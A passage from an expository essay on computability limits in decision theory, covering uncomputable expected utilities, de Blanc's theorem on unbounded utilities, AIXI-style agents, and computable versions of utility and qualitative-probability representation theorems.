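A single gamble can also have a finite expected utility that no algorithm can compute, even if the gamble is easy to simulate. In one such gamble, program k is chosen with probability 2⁻ᵏ, and a fair coin is tossed until the first head, at toss t. The gamble pays 2ᵗ dollars if program k halts on its own code after exactly t steps, and nothing otherwise. Each program that halts contributes 2⁻ᵏ · 2⁻ᵗ · 2ᵗ = 2⁻ᵏ to the expected utility, which is therefore exactly Specker's number s, an uncomputable number.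 The gamble's distribution is still computable, because prizes above 2ᵗ have a total probability below 2⁻ᵗ.

Such values can still be approximated from one side. Hoyrup and Rojas prove that if no utility is negative, a machine can turn the code of any gamble into lower bounds that converge to its expected utility, or grow without limit if the expected utility is infinite. The utility function only has to be lower semicomputable, like the one that gives 10 if a button is ever pushed and 0 otherwise. So an agent can eventually confirm that a gamble is worth more than its price, if it is. But when utilities have no upper limit, the agent can never confirm from the code alone that a gamble is worth less than its price.

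To get upper bounds, she needs a code that contains more information. It could include a list of numbers b₀, b₁, b₂, … with a guarantee that outcomes whose utility exceeds bₙ in absolute value contribute at most 2⁻ⁿ to the expected utility. The machine can then replace utilities above bₙ with bₙ and those below −bₙ with −bₙ, which changes the expected utility by at most 2⁻ⁿ, and use the method for bounded utilities.

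Often the only extra information needed is a number C that the average of u² does not exceed. Outcomes with utilities larger than b in size then contribute at most C/b to the expected utility, so we can take bₙ = 2ⁿC. A normal distribution over sums of money has such a C, since the average of x² is the square of the mean plus the square of the standard deviation. The gambles Gₙ have no common C, because the average of the squared prize in Gₙ is n.

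Another option is to change the metric. The *Wasserstein distance* between two gambles is the largest difference between their expected utilities over all utility functions with slope at most 1. Hoyrup and Rojas show that on a bounded space, a machine can translate between codes based on this distance and codes based on the Prokhorov metric. This equivalence fails when amounts of money are unbounded. Every Gₙ is at Wasserstein distance 1 from "0 for certain", so a machine reading codes based on this distance can soon distinguish Gₙ from "0 for certain".

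### The St Petersburg gamble

Both remedies assume that the gamble has a finite expected utility. In the St Petersburg gamble, someone tosses a fair coin until the first head and pays 2ⁿ dollars if it comes at toss n. A capped version pays nothing if no head comes in the first n tosses. If utility equals money, it is worth

1/2 · 2 + 1/4 · 4 + … + 1/2ⁿ · 2ⁿ = n.

The capped version lies within 2⁻ⁿ of the full gamble, so the capped versions form a code for it. A machine reading this code computes lower bounds of 1, 2, 3 and so on for the expected utility, and must keep raising them forever.

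Russell and Isaacs (2020) argue in *Infinite Prospects* that adding "infinity" to the list of possible values does not solve this. They imagine Lin, who values money linearly and prefers any gamble that is sure to pay at least as much as another and might pay more. For her, the St Petersburg gamble is better than each capped version, so it is worth more than any finite sum. But the gamble always pays a finite sum, so if she owned something worth more than every finite sum, she would be certain to lose by exchanging it for the gamble. So no outcome, finite or infinite, is worth the same to her as the gamble.

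Her preferences can also lead her to a certain loss. Suppose Lin has a St Petersburg ticket, and a stranger offers her $100 to swap it for a ticket for a second, independent St Petersburg gamble. The ride to the stranger's house costs only $50, so she goes. When she arrives, she learns that the second ticket has won $16. Her own ticket is still worth more to her than any finite sum, so she refuses to exchange it for $116 and goes home $50 poorer. She would have refused whatever the second ticket had won. Some philosophers reply that rationality only governs choices at a single time. Russell and Isaacs answer that this would equally undermine a standard argument for Savage's *sure-thing principle*, which says that if you would prefer one option whatever the answer to a question with finitely many possible answers, you should prefer it before you know the answer.

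Goodsell (2023), in *Unbounded Utility*, describes two ways to exclude such gambles. Daniel Bernoulli, Savage and others put a finite limit on the utility of outcomes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, and also Jeffrey, allowed outcomes of any utility but no single gamble with unlimited prizes. Goodsell thinks both restrictions have serious philosophical drawbacks, and he develops a decision theory without them. For a computable agent, the second restriction is also too weak. It makes every expected utility finite, but it still allows the two-prize gambles Gₙ, which were enough to show that no machine can compute expected utilities from codes.

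### De Blanc's theorem

Lin could have avoided her loss by refusing every St Petersburg ticket. But an agent with unbounded utilities who considers every computable environment possible cannot avoid such gambles, because every policy open to her is one.

The first version of this result, by de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, concerns an unknown function from whole numbers to whole numbers. It implies that a computable utility function on the function's outputs has convergent expected utilities exactly when it is bounded. A second paper, de Blanc (2009), *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, covers an agent who interacts with her environment forever. In every round she chooses an action and receives a perception, and whole numbers stand for both. An *environment* is a function from her actions so far to her next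 perception. A *policy* is a function from her past actions and perceptions to her next action. The theorem has three assumptions:

- The agent's prior gives positive probability to every environment that some program computes. It may give positive probability to others too.
- One algorithm takes any program and returns a positive fraction. If the program computes an environment, the prior probability of that environment is at least this fraction. The prior itself need not be computable.
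- Utility depends only on the infinite sequence of perceptions and is *computably unbounded from above*. This means that an algorithm returns, for some finite strings of perceptions, a whole number that is a lower bound on the utility of every sequence that begins with the string, and that these bounds get arbitrarily large. It must hold for the sequences that still agree with what the agent has observed.

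Under these assumptions, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined. If utility is also computably unbounded from below, the expected utility is always undefined.

The proof constructs environments whose utilities grow faster than their probabilities shrink. For each program k, let Eₖ be the environment that runs program k until it prints some number m, then finds a string of perceptions that begins with those the agent has already had and guarantees a utility of at least m. Eₖ shows the agent this string, followed by zeros, whatever she does. An algorithm can write a program for Eₖ and hence, by the second assumption, find a positive fraction rₖ that is no greater than the prior probability of Eₖ.

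Now take any number j and write a program that finds its own number k, computes rₖ, and prints a whole number greater than both j and 1/rₖ. This program halts, so Eₖ is a genuine environment, with a utility above 1/rₖ and a probability of at least rₖ. It therefore adds more than 1 to the expected utility of every policy. As j grows, the utilities exceed every limit, so this construction yields infinitely many different environments, and a sum with infinitely many terms greater than 1 cannot converge. Past observations don't help, because Eₖ predicted them with certainty and is now at least as probable as it was at the start. (De Blanc finds the programs less directly. He shows that the largest number printed by any of the first n programs exceeds every computable function of n infinitely often.)

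If there are only finitely many possible perceptions, a computable utility function is bounded, as the previous section showed, so the theorem does not apply to it. But the theorem covers some utility functions that are not computable. For example, the number of good days before the first bad one is computably unbounded from above, because n good days followed by a bad one guarantee a utility of n. If a perception can be any whole number, such as a bank balance, a utility function can be both computable and unbounded. Tomorrow's balance is an example.

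De Blanc suggests several ways to avoid this problem. One is to let utility depend on something other than perceptions. He calls the paper's third assumption, that utility depends only on perceptions, perhaps its most questionable, since it is like assuming that a person cares about her perceptions of her family and friends and not about the people themselves. The agent could also consider fewer environments. He thinks the simplest solution is a bounded utility function.

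He also mentions an uncomputable utility function, the length of the shortest program that prints the sequence of perceptions. Its expected value is finite under his example prior, which gives program i a weight proportional to 2⁻ⁱ, because program i is only about log i symbols long. The expected value is infinite under Solomonoff's weights, which decrease with a program's length rather than its place in a list. The environment that shows n ones and then zeros has probability at least a constant times 1/(n log² n), and for most n its shortest program is about log n symbols long. Multiplying probability by length gives terms of at least the order of 1/(n log n), and their sum diverges.

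### Bounded utilities under a universal prior

A bounded utility function makes expected utilities finite, but it does not make them computable if the prior is not computable. The best-known example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. It follows the policy with the greatest expected sum of discounted rewards under an interactive version of Solomonoff's mixture. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) replaces the rewards with any continuous utility function on histories. All such functions are bounded when there are finitely many possible actions and perceptions.

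Like Solomonoff's M, the mixture includes programs that stop printing, so the probabilities of the possible next perceptions can add up to less than 1. Wyeth and Hutter compare two interpretations of the missing probability. If it is the probability that the agent dies, finite histories need utilities too. If it represents ignorance of what comes next, a cautious agent assumes the worst continuation.

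In one of their examples, which policy is better depends on what it means for the environment to stop. Every day an agent chooses 1 or 2 and receives that number as a reward. The reward on day t is weighted by 2⁻ᵗ. Whenever she chooses 2, the environment stops with probability 1/2 before she receives that day's reward. Always choosing 1 is worth 1. If stopping means death, always choosing 2 is worth 2 · (1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 2/3. If stopping only means that the model makes no more predictions, and 1 and 2 are the only possible rewards, the worst that can follow is a reward of 1 every day, so always choosing 2 is worth 1 + (1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 4/3.

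Wyeth and Hutter prove that an algorithm can approximate from below both the worst-case value of a policy and the value of the best policy if utility is continuous, lower semicomputable and never negative, and the probabilities are lower semicomputable. Under the death interpretation, this can fail when rewards may be negative, because raising the lower bound on the probability of a loss reduces the estimated value.

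Lower bounds are not enough to confirm that one policy is better than another, because the agent also needs an upper bound on the worse policy's value, which the algorithm never supplies. Wyeth and Hutter note that their theorem does not directly improve on an earlier result by Jan Leike and Hutter, who found policies whose value is within ε of AIXI's. Those policies are only limit-computable, so the agent never knows whether its current approximation is final.

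### Choosing without a mistake

Even if the agent can compute the value of each of her options to any accuracy, no algorithm can always pick the best one.

Suppose one option changes her utility by a real number x, which she receives as a code, and the other leaves it unchanged. If x is 0, she may pick either. But, as with the step function, her algorithm has to pick after reading finitely many zeros, and for some m, both −2⁻ᵐ and 2⁻ᵐ have codes that begin with those zeros. The algorithm picks the same option for both numbers, so it picks the worse option for one of them. If it instead waits until it confirms a difference, it avoids mistakes but never picks an option when there is a tie.

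Giving the algorithm a program for x to inspect, instead of a list of approximations, doesn't help. We can write a program that finds its own code, runs the agent's algorithm on it, and prints zeros until the algorithm chooses. If the algorithm picks the first option after t steps, the program continues with approximations of −2⁻ᵗ, and if it picks the second, with approximations of 2⁻ᵗ.

An agent who accepts a small loss of expected utility can choose between gambles using approximations. Let ε > 0 be the largest loss she will tolerate. She approximates the expected utility of each gamble to within ε/2 and picks the gamble with the highest approximation. The expected utility of her pick is at most ε/2 below its approximation, and that of the best gamble is at most ε/2 above its own, so her pick is within ε of the best. This works for any finite list of gambles if her utility function is bounded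 and computable.

No algorithm can always find a nearly best option in an infinite list, even if one program computes all the values. Given a program p, suppose that option k is worth 1 if p halts after exactly k steps and 0 otherwise. An algorithm that always found an option within 1/2 of the best would solve the halting problem. If it chose option n, we could run p for n steps. If p did not halt at exactly step n, every option would be worth 0 and p would never halt. The agent can still choose among infinitely many options if she can find finitely many that approximate the rest in value. For example, if she is choosing a stake between 0 and 1 and knows a limit on how fast the value changes with the stake, she can compare evenly spaced stakes.

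Near a tie, the algorithm's choice can depend on how the gambles are coded. Suppose two gambles are both worth 8.6 and ε is 0.1. If the first gamble's code leads to the approximation 8.62 and the second's to 8.60, the algorithm picks the first. Another code for the first gamble might lead to 8.58, and then the algorithm picks the second. The algorithm is therefore not *extensional* in Hoyrup and Rojas's sense, which requires the same result for every code of an object.

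An algorithm is extensional if its pick depends only on the options' values, not on how those values are represented. No extensional algorithm can always pick an option within ε of the best. Suppose one option's value is fixed at 0 and the other's rises continuously from −1 to 1. If ε is less than 1, the algorithm must pick the fixed option at the start and the rising one at the end, so its pick must switch somewhere. The pick would then be a computable function of a real number with a jump, which is impossible because computable functions of a real number are continuous.

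An agent who chooses by comparing approximate expected utilities may treat two descriptions of the same gamble differently. If she computes new approximations for every comparison, she may also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A when the three gambles have nearly equal expected utilities. She can prevent such cycles by reusing the first approximation she computes for each gamble.

Tossing a coin removes the dependence on codes altogether. Let d be the value of the first option minus that of the second, and let her pick the first with probability

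- 0 if d ≤ −ε
- (d + ε)/2ε if d is between −ε and ε
- 1 if d ≥ ε.

This probability changes continuously with d, and a machine can compute it. To use it, the machine generates the digits of a random number between 0 and 1 until it can determine whether the number is above or below the probability. With probability 1, this takes finitely many steps. Her pick is still never more than ε worse than the best option, and her chance of picking each option depends only on what the options are worth.

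### Betting on the halting problem

The forum post *A Decision Theory Can Be Rational or Computable, but Not Both* makes the more ambitious argument that any computable agent must sometimes choose irrationally. An agent is asked whether a certain program halts and gets a higher payoff for the correct answer. If she always chooses the option that is best by her own preferences, she answers correctly for every program and so solves the halting problem, which no computable agent can do.

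This argument still holds if the agent accepts a small loss. If the correct answer pays a dollar and the wrong one pays nothing, only the correct answer is within 50 cents of the best. The method for near ties requires the agent to approximate the payoff of each option, and no algorithm can do that for these bets.

Suppose an agent bets on which of two programs will halt first. A correct bet pays 2⁻ᵗ dollars if the program halts after t steps, and neither bet pays if neither program halts. No algorithm always picks the better bet, because both programs could run the algorithm on their own code, then have the one it picks loop forever and the other halt. But the payoffs are computable, so the agent can limit how much she misses out on by choosing wrongly. If she runs both programs for ten steps and neither has halted, she can pick either and miss out on less than a tenth of a cent. If the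 prize is always a dollar, she can miss out on the whole dollar however long she waits before choosing.

Guessing at random on the original question wins 50 cents on average for any program, and no algorithm can guarantee more than that for every program. Suppose a randomized algorithm always answered and won more than 50 cents on average for every program. Its probability of answering "yes" would be above 1/2 for every program that halts and below 1/2 for every program that doesn't. We could compute that probability and compare it with 1/2. They would never be equal, so the comparison would always finish and solve the halting problem.

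A commenter on the post cites Leike's thesis, which proposes considering only limit-computable agents, and the poster accepts this as a reasonable ideal. A limit-computable agent asked whether a program halts can answer "no" while the program runs and change to "yes" if it halts. For each program, her answer is eventually correct and stays correct. This is useful if she can revise her answer without penalty, but a bet with a deadline pays according to her answer at the deadline, which may still be wrong.

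The argument also assumes that the best option by her preferences is the one that in fact pays more. Expected utility theory evaluates options by the agent's credences. If her credence that the program halts is 0.3, then "yes" is worth 30 cents to her and "no" is worth 70 cents, and she is right to answer "no" even if the program halts a year later. Even if she were certain of every theorem of Peano arithmetic, she would not always answer correctly, because some programs run forever but the axioms do not prove that they do. If her credences are computable, so are the values of her bets, and she can choose an option whose value is within ε of the best by her own estimate. She will still answer wrongly about some programs, because her credences about them are inaccurate.

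## Recovering utilities and probabilities from an agent's comparisons

The probabilities and utilities of the agents considered so far were given. An economist studying a real person can find out which of two gambles she prefers, or which of two events she considers more likely, but can't observe any numbers behind her answers. *Representation theorems* show that if an agent's comparisons satisfy certain axioms, some utility function or probability function agrees with all of them. These theorems don't by themselves settle whether an algorithm can find that function.

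### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The best-known theorem about preferences between gambles is due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Write P ≺ Q if the agent strictly prefers Q to P, and P ~ Q if she is indifferent between them. For a number α between 0 and 1, the *mixture* αP + (1 − α)R is the gamble that gives her P with probability α and R otherwise. The axioms are:

- **Order.** For any two gambles, she strictly prefers one of them or is indifferent. If Q is at least as good as P, and R is at least as good as Q, then R is at least as good as P.
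- **Independence.** If P ≺ Q and 0 < α ≤ 1, then αP + (1 − α)R ≺ αQ + (1 − α)R for every gamble R.
- **Archimedean axiom.** If P ≺ Q ≺ R, then some mixture of P and R, with both probabilities positive, is worse than Q, and another is better than Q.

For example, if she prefers 100 dollars to 25 dollars and 25 dollars to nothing, the third axiom requires that some small enough chance of winning 100 dollars is worse to her than a guaranteed 25 dollars, and that some large enough chance is better.

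Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences between gambles with finitely many possible prizes satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that P ≺ Q exactly when EU(P) < EU(Q). The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, so the functions that represent her preferences are exactly those of the form au + b, where a and b are real numbers and a > 0. Gambles with infinitely many possible prizes require a further condition, such as the continuity condition below.

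Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, formalized a proof of the theorem in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check every step. But a checked proof that a utility function exists need not contain a method for computing one. Economists who use the theory to predict behavior need such a method. Milton Friedman and Savage held that people only need to behave as if they calculated expected utilities, but as Lopez-Wild points out, the economist still has to calculate them to predict what people will do.

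The usual proof comes close to providing a method. It fixes two gambles R ≺ S and gives them the values 0 and 1. A gamble P between them gets the value α for which

P ~ (1 − α)R + αS.

A continuity argument shows that exactly one such α exists, but not how to find it. A halving search by the economist could stall at its first step. The search compares P first with the even mixture of R and S, then with a mixture a quarter or three quarters of the way along, and so on. An agent who compares gambles by approximating their expected utilities never finishes comparing two that are equally good, as P and the even mixture may be.

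### Preferences that an algorithm can confirm

Lopez-Wild therefore requires an algorithm only for strict preferences. He calls preferences *computable continuous* if they meet two conditions:

- For every gamble P, the gambles strictly better than P form an open set, and so do the gambles strictly worse than P. In other words, if Q is better than P, then so is every gamble close enough to Q, and likewise for worse gambles.
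- One algorithm takes any simple gamble D and lists balls that together contain exactly the gambles strictly better than D. Another does the same for the gambles strictly worse than D.

If a gamble P is better than D, a machine with P's code can then confirm this by waiting for a listed ball that contains P. If the agent is indifferent, the machine waits forever. To confirm that Q is better than P when neither is simple, the machine searches for a simple gamble that is better than P and worse than Q. Lopez-Wild proves that one exists whenever Q is better than P.

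His main theorem, published in *Synthese* in 2025, concerns an agent with preferences between all gambles on a computable Polish space. If her preferences are computably continuous and satisfy the three axioms, a computable utility function represents them.

The same preferences also have uncomputable utility functions. If u is computable, then u + s, where s is Specker's number, also represents her preferences but is not computable. The useful question is therefore whether she has at least one computable utility function, not whether "her" utility function is computable. Lopez-Wild shows that if she has two computable utility functions, u and au + b, then a and b can be chosen to be computable numbers.

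### Finding the matching mixture

The proof of the theorem amounts to a procedure for measuring utility. Suppose the outcomes are sums of money from 0 to 100 dollars, and the agent's preferences are those of someone whose utility for x dollars is √x/10. The economist doesn't know this and wants to find her utility for 25 dollars. He chooses "nothing for certain" as R and "100 dollars for certain" as S. A mixture of R and S that gives a chance q of winning 100 dollars has value q on his scale.

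If he starts by comparing 25 dollars with an even chance of 100, he gets no answer, because √25/10 = 1/2 and she is indifferent. So he runs two tests in parallel. One tries to confirm that 25 dollars for certain is better than a 1/3 chance of 100, and the other that it is worse than a 2/3 chance. Every number is above 1/3 or below 2/3, so at least one test must succeed. As soon as one does, he discards the bottom third of the interval from 0 to 1 if it was the first test, or the top third if it was the second.

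For 25 dollars both tests would succeed, and which one finishes first depends on the details of the algorithm. Suppose the first one does. The value must then lie between 1/3 and 1, so he divides this interval into thirds and tests 5/9 and 7/9. The value is 1/2, so the test for whether it is above 5/9 runs until he stops it. The other test confirms that it is below 7/9, which leaves the interval from 1/3 to 7/9. Each round leaves two thirds of the previous interval. After 12 rounds, the interval's length is (2/3)¹² ≈ 0.0077, so any number in it is within 0.01 of the utility.

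The number tested can still equal the value. For example, a prize of 100/9 dollars has utility 1/3, so the test at 1/3 would never finish. But the test at 2/3 succeeds, because the utility can't equal both numbers.

For gambles better than S or worse than R, Lopez-Wild mixes the gamble with R or S, respectively, before comparing it. Suppose the economist had chosen 16 dollars for certain as S. Since 16 dollars has utility 0.4 in the original units and 25 dollars has 0.5, 25 dollars is worth 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 on the new scale. No mixture of R and S is worth that much. But the agent prefers a 5/6 chance of 25 dollars to 16 dollars for certain, which shows that 25 dollars is worth more than 6/5. In general, P is worth more than a fraction q > 1 exactly when a 1/q chance of P, with R otherwise, is better than S. For gambles worse than R, the economist compares a mixture with S to R. For instance,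 P is worth less than −1 exactly when an even mixture of P and S is worse than R. The economist can run such tests for all whole numbers in parallel until he has an upper and a lower bound, then start dividing the interval between them.

The preprint treats fractions outside the range of the utility function as a separate case. An algorithm can't always recognize these fractions, but it doesn't have to, because the diluted comparisons give correct results for them too.

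The economist also has to find R and S. He can test pairs of simple gambles until he confirms a strict preference. If the agent is indifferent between all gambles, a constant utility function represents her, but the search never ends, and he can't learn this from any number of failed tests. A suitable program still exists for each agent, since either a constant function works or some program has the right R and S built in. But the economist can't rely on this search if he wants one procedure that works for every agent.

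Prasad (2023), in *Expected Utility from a Constructive Viewpoint*, finds the same difficulty in constructive mathematics, where a proof may not assume that every statement is either true or false. There, being unable to rank two gambles differs from being indifferent between them. For example, one gamble might pay x dollars and another 1 dollar, where the agent can only confirm that x lies in smaller and smaller intervals. If x is exactly 1, she can never confirm that either gamble is better or that they are equal. Prasad gives an example in which preferences satisfy constructive versions of the axioms but no suitable utility function exists. The problem arises when the agent's information doesn't let her rank any two gambles, because the classical argument would conclude that she is indifferent between all of them. Prasad restores the theorem by assuming that one can establish at the start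 either that some gamble is strictly better than another or that the agent is indifferent between all gambles.

Someone who has to choose by a deadline will pick one of two gambles even if she is indifferent or hasn't yet found a difference, so her choice does not confirm a strict preference. But if the economist knows that she never picks an option more than ε worse than the alternative, an ordinary halving search using her actual choices will find her utility to within slightly more than ε.

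### Which utility functions the theorem covers

The continuity condition excludes unbounded utility functions. The gambles from the previous section, which pay n dollars with probability 1/n, converge to getting nothing for certain as n grows. An agent whose utility equals money, without limit, prefers each of these gambles to 50 cents for certain, and prefers 50 cents to nothing. The gambles she considers worse than 50 cents therefore do not form an open set, because they include getting nothing for certain but exclude gambles arbitrarily close to it. A similar sequence exists for any unbounded utility function.

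Lopez-Wild's theorem covers normal distributions over sums of money, as he wanted, but only for agents whose utility for money has both an upper and a lower limit. This excludes linear and logarithmic utility. The matching procedure works without these limits. If an agent can confirm strict preferences between gambles with finitely many prizes, the economist can find the agent's utility for any sum of money, however large. Without a limit on utilities, though, the agent can't compare all other gambles from their Prokhorov codes.

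Conversely, Lopez-Wild proves that every computable utility function on a *computably compact* space yields computable continuous preferences. In such a space, an algorithm can take any list of c.e. open sets that covers the whole space and find a finite part of the list that already covers it. Whether the result holds without this assumption is an open question, according to the preprint, which Lopez-Wild posted in 2024 and again in April 2026.

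A short argument that is not in the preprint shows that bounded utilities are enough. Lopez-Wild's proof uses compactness only to obtain a computable bound on the utility function u, but any bounded function has a whole-number bound, which we can build into the program. By Hoyrup and Rojas's theorem on integration, a machine can therefore compute EU(P) from the code of any gamble P. If D is a simple gamble, EU(D) is a finite sum and is also computable. An algorithm can then list balls whose union is exactly the set of gambles with EU(P) > EU(D), and do the same for EU(P) < EU(D). The first condition also holds, because expected utility with a bounded, computable u varies continuously with the gamble.

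The utility function x/(1 + |x|) yields computable continuous preferences on the whole real line, which is not compact. So preferences that satisfy the three axioms are computable continuous if and only if they have a bounded computable utility function. Compactness still matters for converting programs for utility functions into programs for preferences, because an algorithm can use it to find the bound.

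### Preferences between bundles of goods

Economists also study choices that involve no chance, such as choices between bundles of goods. Without probabilities there are no mixtures to measure utilities with, so a utility function only has to put the bundles in the right order. *An Elementary Proof That Well-Behaved Utility Functions Exist* cites a textbook version of a classical theorem associated with Gérard Debreu, which guarantees that complete, transitive and continuous preferences on a connected region of Euclidean space have a continuous utility function.

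Richter and Wong (1996), in *Computability of Preference, Utility, and Demand*, prove that an agent's preferences are computable if and only if a computable utility function represents them. The agent compares bundles whose quantities are computable numbers, and Richter and Wong code each bundle as a program that approximates its quantities. Here, her preferences are computable if an algorithm takes the programs for two bundles and returns 1 exactly when she strictly prefers the first. If she doesn't, the algorithm may run forever.

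The usual construction of a utility function requires recognizing when the agent is indifferent, which in general no algorithm can do. Richter and Wong use only strict preferences. If the agent is indifferent between all bundles, a constant function works. Otherwise their construction has four steps:

1. List all pairs of bundles with rational quantities in which she strictly prefers the first bundle to the second.
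2. For each pair, search for a rational bundle that she ranks strictly between the two, and strictly above or below every bundle selected earlier. There always is one. Because her preferences are computable, some bundle lies strictly between any two that she ranks strictly, and by continuity a rational bundle close enough to it does too. Repeating this argument yields enough such bundles to avoid ties with the earlier ones.
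3. Assign the fractions between 0 and 1 to the selected bundles as utilities, in an order that agrees with her preferences and eventually uses every fraction.
4. For any other bundle x, list the selected bundles that she likes better than x and those that she likes less. Their utilities give upper and lower bounds on the utility of x, and the bounds converge.

*A recursive counterexample to Debreu's theorem* (Bridges and Richman, 1991) gives a counterexample to Debreu's theorem in recursive, or computable, mathematics. Richter and Wong (2000) cite it in *Computable preference and utility*. It doesn't contradict their own theorem, which assumes that preferences come with an algorithm that confirms every strict preference. Debreu's assumptions of completeness, transitivity and continuity don't provide such an algorithm.

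An example that comes from neither paper shows why the algorithm is needed. An agent likes exactly s teaspoons of sugar in her tea, where s is Specker's number, and prefers amounts closer to s. Her preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and the utility function −|x − s| represents them, but no computable utility function does. For any fraction q > 0, she prefers q/2 teaspoons to 3q/2 exactly when s is less than q. If her utility function were computable, an algorithm could confirm every such preference and so approximate s from above. Since s can also be approximated from below, it would then be computable, which it is not.

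Richter and Wong also consider an economist who sees only what a person buys at various prices and incomes. A bundle of goods is *revealed preferred* to another if the person bought it when she could have afforded the other. The *Strong Axiom of Revealed Preference* forbids cycles in this relation. Suppose apples cost 1 dollar and pears cost 2, and she buys two pears for 4 dollars when she could have bought two apples and a pear for the same amount. Later, apples cost 2 dollars and pears cost 1, and she buys two apples and a pear for 5 dollars when she could have bought two pears. Each bundle is revealed preferred to the other, which violates the axiom.

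Richter and Wong prove that if a person always spends her whole income and her purchases satisfy the Strong Axiom, then some computable utility function accounts for any finite set of observed purchases with computable prices, incomes and quantities. With infinitely many observations, such a function may not exist. They describe a computable rule for buying goods that satisfies the Strong Axiom, but every utility function that could account for it is discontinuous and so uncomputable.

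### From "more likely" to probabilities

The same questions arise for credences. Someone may be sure that rain is more likely than snow tomorrow without having a number in mind for either. The theory of *qualitative probability* starts from such comparisons. Write A ⪯ B if the agent considers B at least as likely as A, and A ≺ B if she considers B strictly more likely. Lopez-Wild, in the preprint on computable qualitative probability, uses these axioms:

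- **Order.** She can compare any two events, and her comparisons are transitive. No event is less likely than the impossible event or more likely than the certain one.
- **Additivity.** If A₁ ⪯ B₁ and A₂ ⪯ B₂, and B₁ and B₂ are disjoint, then A₁ ∪ A₂ ⪯ B₁ ∪ B₂. If either of the first two comparisons is strict, so is the last.
- **Monotone continuity.** If the events A₁ ⊆ A₂ ⊆ … have the union A, and B is at least as likely as every Aₙ, then B is at least as likely as A.
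- **Atomlessness.** Every event more likely than the impossible event contains a part that is strictly more likely than the impossible event and strictly less likely than the whole.

In 1964 C. Villegas proved that when the events form a σ-algebra and these axioms hold, exactly one probability function agrees with all the comparisons. Monotone continuity makes this function countably additive, and atomlessness makes it unique. If instead the agent's only events concern whether it will rain, and she considers rain more likely than not, then every probability of rain strictly between 1/2 and 1 agrees with her comparisons, and only some of these numbers are computable. An agent who also has opinions about a long series of coin tosses can make finer comparisons, which narrow the range of probabilities.

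For a computable version, Lopez-Wild assumes that a countable algebra of simple events generates the σ-algebra and that, as before, an algorithm can combine simple events. He adds the condition that one algorithm, given any simple event, lists the simple events that are strictly less likely and those that are strictly more likely. He concludes that the agent's probability function is computable, and that an algorithm can compute it from her comparisons.

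Conversely, if the probabilities of simple events are computable, the usual test for unequal real numbers confirms every strict comparison. So an agent who satisfies the axioms has computable credences exactly when an algorithm can list her strict comparisons. Lopez-Wild offers this as an interpretation of the "computable Bayesian agents" in the work of Belot, Zaffora Blando, and Huttegger and colleagues that does not require the agent to have any numbers in her head.

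### Splitting events into equal halves

Calculating a probability from comparisons is simplest when the economist knows that the agent considers some coin fair. To find her probability of rain, he lists the eight results of three tosses and compares rain with the event that one of the first k results occurs, for every k from 0 to 8. He runs all the tests for "more likely" and "less likely" in parallel. If her probability of rain is 0.3, he can confirm that she considers rain more likely than the first two results combined and less likely than the first three combined, so her probability lies between 0.25 and 0.375.

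If her probability is exactly 3/8, the comparison with three results never finishes, but the tests still show that rain is more likely than two results and less likely than four. With n tosses, he can always find bounds on her probability that are at most 2 · 2⁻ⁿ apart. Lopez-Wild's version relies on deciding when two events are equally likely, which no algorithm can do in general. The strict tests make that decision unnecessary.

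An agent need not consider any coin fair, so the general proof constructs the equivalent of one by splitting events into equally likely halves. Suppose her only coin lands heads a third of the time. The first two tosses have these probabilities:

| Result | Probability |
|---|---|
| HH | 1/9 |
| HT | 2/9 |
| TH | 2/9 |
| TT | 4/9 |

We put TT into one half, B, and HT and TH into the other, C. Both have probability 4/9 so far, and HH is left over with probability 1/9. We then split HH in the same way according to the next two tosses, which leaves HHHH with probability 1/81. Continuing this way makes B the event that the first pair of tosses other than HH is TT, and C the event that this pair contains one head and one tail. Each has probability 1/2.

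For other events, the two sides may not match exactly at any stage. The algorithm then keeps two growing events, B and C, and a shrinking remainder, D. It searches for ways of dividing up the remainder that satisfy three strict comparisons:

- B is less likely than C ∪ D.
- C is less likely than B ∪ D.
- The new remainder is less likely than the part of the old one that it has just assigned to B and C.

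The first two conditions mean that the probabilities of B and C differ by less than the probability of D. The third means that the probability of D falls by more than half at each stage, so it tends to 0 and the two sides become equally likely. The algorithm can split each half again to obtain 4, 8, 16 or more equally likely events, which it then uses as the economist used the results of the fair coin.

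Lopez-Wild's lemma about halves is slightly too strong. It requires both halves to be almost-computable events, which is impossible for the biased coin. Every almost-computable event about coin tosses is simple, and every simple event about this coin has a probability of the form m/3ⁿ, which is never 1/2 because 3ⁿ is odd. In the example, neither half's list of cylinders covers the sequence in which all tosses land heads. But that sequence has probability 0, so the algorithm can still confirm every strict comparison between a simple event and one of the halves. The theorem still holds if the lemma allows exceptions of probability 0.

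### Recovering both at once

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem takes the probabilities in each gamble as known. This suits lotteries, but not bets on presidential races or stock prices, where the economist has to discover the agent's probabilities too. Savage's theorem derives both the utility function and the probability function from preferences between *acts*, where an act assigns an outcome to every state of the world. Both of Lopez-Wild's preprints leave a computable version of Savage's theorem to future work, and he hopes that a single natural condition on preferences will make both functions computable. His 2026 dissertation proves the two separate theorems, according to its abstract, which does not mention a joint one.

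The economist can combine the two procedures if he already knows that the agent maximizes expected utility. Suppose an algorithm can confirm her strict preferences between acts that have finitely many outcomes, each tied to a simple event. The economist picks a good prize S and a bad prize R. If she would rather win S when A occurs than when B occurs, with R otherwise in both cases, she considers A more likely than B. Her preferences between such bets give him the comparisons he needs to compute her probabilities, as long as these are countably additive and atomless. He can then measure her utility for any other prize from her preferences between that prize and bets on events whose probabilities he has computed. Events with approximately the right probabilities are enough.

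A full counterpart of Savage's theorem would have to start from axioms instead of assuming that the agent maximizes expected utility. It would also need codes for acts with infinitely many possible outcomes. Savage's axioms also allow merely finitely additive probabilities on all sets of states, which Lopez-Wild argues are never computable. Adding monotone continuity would exclude these probabilities, but it would give up the generality that led Savage to reject countable additivity. Gaifman and Liu's version needs only a countable algebra of events. When the simple events concern coin tosses, every finitely additive probability on them is already countably additive, so a computable theorem could start with this case without an extra axiom.

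## Is computability a standard of rationality?

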